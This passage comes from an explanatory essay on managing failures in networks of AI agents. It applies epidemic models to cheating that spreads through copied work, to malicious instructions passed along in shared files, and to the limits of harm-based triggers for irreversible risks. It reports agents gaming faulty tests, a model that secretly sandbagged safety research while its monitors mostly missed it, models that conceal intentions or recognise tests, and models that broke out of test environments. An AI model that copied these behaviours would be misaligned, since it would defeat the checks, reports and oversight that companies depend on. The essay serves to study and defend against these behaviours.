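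The network results are weaker evidence of copying than the planted records are. The planted cheater's six neighbours made up only about 3% of the 191 other live agents in its network, so most of the 11% that cheated early probably had another reason. They may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Spread also depended heavily on the task. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, even though those networks also had a planted cheater.

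The 94% figure is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing an accepted cheat, not how often agents at real companies see one. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, gave every agent a test that no honest solution could pass, and used GPT-5.6 Luna for about four fifths of the agents. Most real programming tasks have an honest solution, which gives agents less reason to copy a cheat. The study shows that one agent's misconduct can cause another's and that testing agents in isolation can miss this, but it doesn't measure the rate of spread in deployed systems.

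### Reproduction numbers for agents

In 2024, researchers showed that malicious instructions could pass between agents. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) cites one example, Agent Smith, in which harmful behaviour spread among agents that met in random pairs. That result is now dated because the models have changed so much, but newer studies measure the spread more carefully.

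In the simplest epidemic model, an affected agent meets c others and affects each with probability p, so R = c × p, and the failure tends to spread when c is greater than 1/p. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) apply this model in *Mind Viruses* to ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They simulated chains of agents that met briefly and then lost their conversation history, so an idea could survive only in files. When an agent had stored the idea in a file that it loaded automatically at the start of each session, it passed the idea on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings per agent would be enough for spread. The rate fell to 17% when the idea was stored elsewhere, and spread would then take about six meetings per agent.

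For copied cheating, honest work matters too. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, considered agents that each read k pieces of earlier work that had passed an automatic check. Suppose a small share x of that work consists of cheats. An agent has a chance of about k × x of seeing one, and then cheats with probability θ. Honest solutions appear at a rate u, the agent's normal success rate. In the next round the share of cheats is therefore about k × x × θ ÷ u, which gives

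R = k × θ ÷ u

This R measures how much the share of cheats grows from one round to the next, not how many agents one agent affects, but cheating still spreads only when R is above 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents read five earlier solutions and cheat 10% of the time after seeing one cheat. If they solve 80% of tasks honestly, R is about 0.6 and cheating fades. If the tasks are harder and they solve only 25% honestly, R is 2 and cheating spreads. A company could therefore see cheating start to spread after it gives the same agents harder work.

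Hu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across all tasks. But on hard tasks, cheating by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro grew more common along a chain of agents, even after the trained cheater that started it had left. As agents copied the code, they also added comments that made the cheat sound more legitimate.

Some models were far more susceptible than others. After seeing ten examples from one trained cheater, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. But even GPT-5.5 cheated in about a quarter of the cases where its first attempt had failed and the checker had sent it the error report. In Vaid's experiments, OpenAI's models copied and a newer Claude refused, so a company shouldn't assume that one developer's models are immune.

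*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) estimates a reproduction number (R) in the usual epidemiological sense, by tracing who affected whom. The researchers simulated three groups of 30 people, each with a personal AI assistant. The assistants couldn't contact one another, but their users shared files. The researchers planted malicious instructions in three files per group and tested four models. Assistants affected early on each affected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. R later fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out.

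More than half of the affected assistants affected no others, while the top fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. The estimates of R are rough because each is based on only 19 to 30 early cases. The highest estimate is due in large part to one assistant that affected 19 others. The researchers had refined the instructions against each model in advance, so these numbers come from a prepared attack rather than an ordinary mistake.

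There is little evidence of such spread outside experiments. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to start self-spreading ideas but no sign that any had been very successful. In their simulations, harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass them on. They call the risk real but currently limited.

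### Acting early and cutting links

When failures do spread, the reopening rule's main reason for acting early applies again. If each affected agent affects 1.5 others, one case grows to about 21 after five rounds of transmission and 171 after ten. Waiting ten rounds instead of five therefore multiplies the number of affected agents by about eight, whereas it would only double the number if incidents were independent.

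Growth won't always be that fast. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the number of affected assistants rose by roughly one every two time steps with most models, because people exchanged files at a limited rate. But assistants stayed affected once they had taken up the instructions. If each one does harm every day until someone repairs it, total harm still grows more than in proportion to the delay, as it did with unrepaired security flaws.

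A trigger for spread also has to treat related incidents differently from an estimate of the incident rate, which counts two failures with the same source as one. Two agents failing after reading the same shared file is a stronger reason to act than two unrelated failures, because a third agent may be reading the file now. The response probably has to be automatic, because a cheat could pass through several agents before a person had read the first alert. Rounds in Vaid's experiments were short, with each agent using its tools at most 20 times.

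Reducing each agent's permissions limits the damage it can do. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* recommends this for customer support agents, on the assumption that someone will sometimes mislead them. Cutting links between agents can reduce the number that a spreading failure reaches, which reducing permissions doesn't do.

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that can each refund up to $100. A false claim about the refund policy starts with one agent, and each agent that believes it makes one wrong refund. Every agent shares notes with six others and has a 25% chance of convincing each, so R is 1.5. If the agents mix at random, a standard epidemic formula gives the share z that a large outbreak eventually reaches:

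z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

With R at 1.5, z is about 58%, so the company loses up to $58,000. Halving the refund limit halves that maximum loss to $29,000. If the company instead lets each agent share notes with only two others, R falls to 0.5. The claim then reaches two agents on average, including the first, so the expected loss is at most $200.

The links between agents consist partly of permissions, such as permission to write to a shared library. Withdrawing that permission may do more good than withdrawing several unrelated to communication.

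Teams of agents use links for good reasons, however. Niu and colleagues model a false claim in a network where every agent has k links, so that

R = q × τ × k

Here q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim, and τ is the expected number of times each link exposes an agent to it. In their illustration, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and improve their answers by majority vote with their neighbours. Each agent needs 16 links to be right 90% of the time. With τ at 0.12 and q at one third, R is 0.64 at 16 links and reaches 1 at 25, so networks with 16 to 24 links per agent are accurate enough and don't sustain an error. If q is two thirds, R is 1.28 at 16 links, so no network meets both requirements. The gain in accuracy depends on agents making independent errors, so copies of one model would probably gain less from their links.

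In this model, removing links does not change R if agents send the same number of messages to fewer recipients, because each remaining link then carries more exposure. A company should therefore limit total messages as well as the number of recipients.

Niu and colleagues also planted false answers among six copies of the model Grok 4.3. With two, four and five links per agent, an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 immediate neighbours adopted the false answer, always a third of those exposed. But the researchers had given every source a reliability score, and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The test confirms that more links mean more exposure, but it doesn't show how easily agents believe false claims in normal work.

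A company often doesn't need to cut every link between its agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a few widely read files caused much of the spread, so checking those files first could prevent a lot of it with little effort. Limiting how many others an agent can reach can also help. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that failures spread much less through a six-agent team when the first affected agent could reach only one other agent.

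Warnings are the closest equivalent to a vaccine. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' simulations, adding a short paragraph about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions almost completely stopped such ideas. In Vaid's networks, cheating stood at 12% after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings and 30% when they didn't. Timing made a large difference. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. A shared library that holds back new work until it passes further checks would give warnings time to arrive.

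### Resetting agents and cleaning shared files

People usually recover from COVID-19 without treatment and gain some immunity, but an affected agent may do neither. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the assistants' memories retained the planted instructions at a rate of almost 100% for as long as the researchers followed them, up to 15 time steps. So disconnecting affected agents doesn't cure them, no matter how long they stay disconnected.

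However, a company can reset thousands of agents at once, which no health service can do for its patients. Vaid's results suggest that resetting can work well. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had an empty record.

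Resetting agents fails if they then read the same contaminated files. One file in *Share-Borne AI Virus* kept affecting new assistants for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 cases in its group. In another run, one chain of transmission paused for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants. An affected assistant typically took 10 steps to affect another. A company that waited twice that long, 20 steps, without a new case before reconnecting its agents would have done so just before the failures resumed.

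The company should therefore first stop agents from writing to shared files, then find everything the affected agents wrote and remove or restore it, and only then reset the agents. Software can help with the search. An automatic classifier in *Share-Borne AI Virus* flagged all the affected memories it checked, though it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless instructions. The test covered only one kind of attack, so a company shouldn't expect the classifier to catch every memory affected by other kinds.

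Resetting agents leaves them as susceptible as before unless the company also adds a warning, changes the model or corrects whatever led them to copy the bad example. To test the repair, the company could reconnect a small group and plant a harmless, traceable error in the group's shared files. If each agent that copies the error passes it to fewer than one other agent on average, the company has some evidence that R is below 1 and can reconnect the next group. Agents may be more likely to copy a real failure than the planted error, so the company should keep tracing which agents read which files as the network grows.

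## Harms too severe to use as a trigger

If a company reconnects a few agents to see whether errors still spread, and they do, it can disconnect them again. Every rule triggered by a bad result depends on being able to correct the mistake, so it fails if the first bad result can't be undone.

### The argument against waiting

The argument has four steps:

1. A trigger based on outcomes responds only after some harm has happened.
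2. Tightening then helps by preventing further harm, so people must survive the first harm and still be able to act.
3. Some harms cannot be undone, and a few might leave nobody able to act.
4. A rule for those harms therefore has to respond to something that comes before them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that people had learned to live with poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error because even the worst of these left most of humanity alive. To "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience" is no use against an existential risk, because there would be no chance to learn from the first error. He concluded that societies have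 to anticipate such dangers and pay to prevent them without waiting for one to happen.

Very few agents have permissions that could lead to harm too severe to use as a trigger. Most irreversible harms are smaller, such as a death or the publication of someone's medical records. Other people can still learn from these harms, so a company could in principle use one as a trigger for withdrawing permissions. Whether it should do so depends on how many victims it is willing to accept before it acts.

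Governments accepted some deaths during the pandemic. By Ferguson and colleagues' estimates for Britain, there was about one death for every five hospital admissions. At that rate, officials who waited for 80 admissions a day before locking down, as in the first Austin model, would accept about 16 deaths for each day at that level. Governments accepted such deaths partly because they could not find out how far it was safe to reopen without letting some people become infected. This was grim but defensible, because a permanent lockdown would also have done great harm and because the city would survive to use what it learned.

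A short calculation shows how little a trigger helps with rare disasters. Suppose a company notices every incident at once and permanently withdraws the permission after the first. If it would otherwise have expected m independent incidents over the agent's working life, it now expects

1 − e^(−m)

The trigger prevents about 90% of the expected incidents when m is 10, 37% when m is 1, and only 5% when m is 0.1. Even a perfect trigger does almost nothing about a disaster that will probably happen at most once, because it can only prevent repeats.

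### Whether smaller failures give enough warning

The usual reply is that weaker systems would usually fail in smaller ways first, as in the slow takeoff that Krakovna considered, and people could fix the causes before a stronger system caused a disaster. This hope is also a reason to release a model in stages. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) calls OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 language model the standard example of using time as a policy tool.

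Small failures work well as a trigger when they have the same cause as the severe ones. Suppose an agent sometimes emails the wrong customer, and 1 in 1,000 of these mistakes reveals something ruinous. On average, 999 lesser mistakes will come before the first ruinous one. A company that finds and fixes the flaw after ten mistakes has run only about a 1% risk of disaster.

That 1% depends on people noticing the ten mistakes, having time to act on them, and fixing their causes. Both labs learned from the break-ins of 2026, as the reply says they should, but months passed before anyone noticed the break-ins, and with a more dangerous model that might have been too long.

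*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that AI developers can learn as older industries did. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by studying accidents, but a global or irreversible AI accident would remove that opportunity. Capabilities may also improve faster than safeguards. An AI system might conceal what it can do or get around its restrictions, and competition may push companies to put speed before safety.

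The strongest objection to relying on small failures as a warning is that an agent might conceal its harmful intentions. An agent that misreads addresses will also do so when little is at stake, so its record will show the problem. An agent that behaved well only until it had enough access to do something harmful would leave no such record. Nobody knows how likely this is, and ordinary carelessness explains most of the incidents that companies have reported. Gradual deployment is therefore a good way to find an agent's mistakes, but it is much less reliable for ruling out deliberate deception.

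### When a clean record misleads

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) defines staged deployment as starting with a few applications and a small number of users, then gradually widening access as monitoring increases the developer's confidence in the model. Staged deployment was one of 27 safety measures in the study's survey of 76 experts, but not one of the eight the study singled out as priorities.

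Staged release can miss risks that appear only at scale. A hundred trading agents might be too few to move a market, however long the trial lasts, while 100,000 copies reacting in the same way could crash it. A trial can also miss malicious users, because they may be rare and can wait for the full release. Suppose one user in a million is able and willing to use an agent for a serious attack. A trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a release to 100 million users would include about 100 of them. The chance of seeing an attack during the trial is probably lower still, since an attacker who expects a full release has a reason not to reveal a method that the developer could then block.

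The last stage may also be impossible to reverse. A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can monitor it and withdraw access. But if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy. Commey's model therefore adds a separate penalty for releases that nobody can recall.

This drawback doesn't settle whether to publish the model, because a well-funded attacker may steal it or find a substitute while many defenders go without. In the standard case, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers need an average of about 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute and defenders need 1.43. Restricting the model then gives those attackers a head start, but it can still be the better choice if it keeps out many casual attackers. Each of the four release policies Commey compared came out best under some assumptions. The last stage can't be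 reversed, which is a reason to gather evidence before entering it.

A record can show no harm because a safeguard has stopped detecting it. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, software that screens for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A harm that nobody would survive could never appear in the record, because no one would be left to write it down.

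Test results can mislead too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or merely taught them to do well on the benchmarks. Monitors don't necessarily solve the problem, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had secretly done worse work on some safety research and that its monitors had mostly missed it.

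METR reached a similar conclusion when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low. This was mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

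This review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. If METR is right, there has been no catastrophe so far because models are not capable of causing one, so the lack of one is little evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe.

### Acting on capability before harm

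If limited capability keeps the risk low, a developer can watch for when it no longer does. Under many labs' safety policies, the developer tests what a model can do and, if the model passes a set level, must have stronger safeguards in place before continuing. Stelling and colleagues describe this as a pair of thresholds, one for a measure of risk and one for how well the safeguards work. If the safeguards fall short, the developer should pause.

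For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, a trigger based on harm would take effect only after an attack. One based on capability could take effect before release, if expert testers found that the model gave real help with a difficult step.

The closest equivalent in England's roadmap was the test for new variants, which let ministers delay a step before hospitals filled up. Epidemiologists understood fairly well how a more transmissible virus would lead to more patients, but the link between an AI model's test score and a catastrophe is much less certain. Stelling and colleagues therefore want thresholds to include a safety margin.

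Most experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey agreed that red lines set by a third party, which would immediately halt a model's development or deployment if crossed, would effectively reduce risk. Agreement ranged from 51% to 78%, depending on the kind of risk. However, the experts were told to assume that the law required the measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, and only 7.9% of them came from industry.

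Existing policies are much looser than those red lines. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement and on a demanding standard, and Anthropic has revised its policy several times since. But a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the standard alone doesn't explain the low scores.

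### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold serves as an early warning because faster research, though not a harm in itself, could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has developed safeguards for them.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to cross the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of capability progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. For the doubling to count, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to speed up progress even further.

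To check the second condition, the company has to choose a measure of capability, estimate how fast it would have risen without AI's help, and decide how much of the difference to credit to AI. People reasonably disagreed about each of these during 2026.

In its February report, Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but said that the evidence in the report did not establish it. Part of that evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

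The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but the private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR had access to the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97.

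METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

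The same day, METR published its own estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra's view that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with a range that wide. Eales and colleagues had a similar problem when they measured the effect of England's reopening steps. A company that waits until it is confident the true figure is above 2 will probably act well after crossing the threshold. If it acts as soon as 2 is plausible, it will sometimes act too early, but a false alarm may be much less damaging than a late response.

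Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who could see that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way. The measurements are also getting worse. The ai.rud.is post reports that Anthropic's best tests of research tasks have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the top for the tests to separate them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from later in November, also finds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

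On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, in a document about its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

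Acting on a forecast makes sense here because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished, much as deaths in an epidemic lag behind infections. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

Crossing the threshold also had weaker consequences than the word "trigger" suggests. Anthropic's policy calls for more monitoring of its own AI development, more security research and further risk reports. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but doesn't commit the company to following them alone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that version 3 of the policy had abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not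 show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a threshold is this hard to measure, but it also leaves outsiders unable to predict what the company will do when it crosses one.

On November 30, without waiting for harm, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports him saying that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. The delay resembles a gate more than the summer's halts did, although Anthropic again decides whether it has passed. In the same essay, Amodei called on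 governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

### Sorting permissions by whether anyone can undo the action

A threshold for a whole model is too coarse for most decisions about agents. A company can decide whether an agent may edit a web page without forecasting AI progress, by asking what would happen if the agent used that permission badly. It can then choose what kind of evidence to rely on based on the answer.

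The division below is an inference from these arguments, though published frameworks contain parts of it. Anthropic's risk report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching the criteria for releasing and retracting agents to their autonomy and the sensitivity of their work. Before critical uses such as clinical care, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) would require formal safety analysis, independent attempts to make the system fail, and regulatory approval where it applies.

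The example is a company that sells medical equipment and runs an agent with three permissions.

| If the agent makes a mistake | Permission | What decides whether the agent keeps it | Response to a bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can undo it | Edit product pages | The incident rate | Require approval for edits, then withdraw the permission if the repair fails |
| The company can recover, at a cost | Order stock | Near misses, under fixed spending limits | Pause ordering and investigate |
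| Nobody can undo it | Send patients' records to hospitals | Tests beforehand, and a person's approval of every transfer | Stop all transfers until someone has explained the event |

The reopening rule works well for product pages, where the company can accept a few mistakes to find out what the agent can do. It might allow one wrong edit per 1,000, since staff can restore an old version in a minute. But a wrong dose or safety warning could injure someone before staff restored the page, so the company should not give the agent permission to edit those parts.

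Orders need a spending limit that works even if the company doesn't notice a fault. Suppose the payment software blocks any order that is above $500 or would bring the day's total above $3,000. If a fault goes undetected for 21 days, the company can lose at most $63,000. If the company could not afford that loss, the limit is too high, however good the agent's record. The company can also watch for near misses and pause ordering if, for instance, the software blocks four orders in a week.

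The patients' records are different because one bad transfer could permanently expose thousands of people's information. The company should first test the agent on invented records in a sealed copy of its systems and have outsiders try to trick it into sending the records to the wrong place. Even after these tests, the agent should only prepare each transfer for a person to approve. To keep reviewers attentive, the company should ask for few approvals and regularly plant mistakes among them. It could also cap each transfer at ten patients, so that if both the agent and the reviewer failed, the transfer would harm at most ten people.

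Whether an action is reversible can depend on how quickly someone notices it. If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days, a bad deletion can be undone until day 30 and is permanent afterwards. If an agent wrongly deletes 50 files a year and staff notice 90% of the deletions in time, five files are lost permanently. Keeping deleted files for 90 days might save most of those five and would probably be cheaper than having a person approve every deletion. Giving staff more time to undo mistakes can sometimes make it safe for the company to learn from them when it wasn't before.

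Harmless permissions can also combine into a dangerous one. An agent allowed to read patients' files and edit public web pages can publish a patient's file, although neither permission alone allows this. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deciding what agents should be allowed to do, therefore has organisations assess all of an agent's permitted actions together, including their order and combined effects. The resulting document sets out what the agent may do, what it must never do, which actions need approval, and when to revoke its authority. If no acceptable set of actions remains, the organisation should not deploy the agent.

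This sorting works only if an agent can't exceed its permissions. Capable models may be able to, as shown by those that broke out of their test environments in 2026. An agent that is allowed only to edit web pages, but can break into the server behind them, could cause any kind of harm in the table. A company should therefore have a new model's hacking abilities tested before giving it even the reversible permissions, and keep it in stronger isolation if it might be able to get around its permissions.
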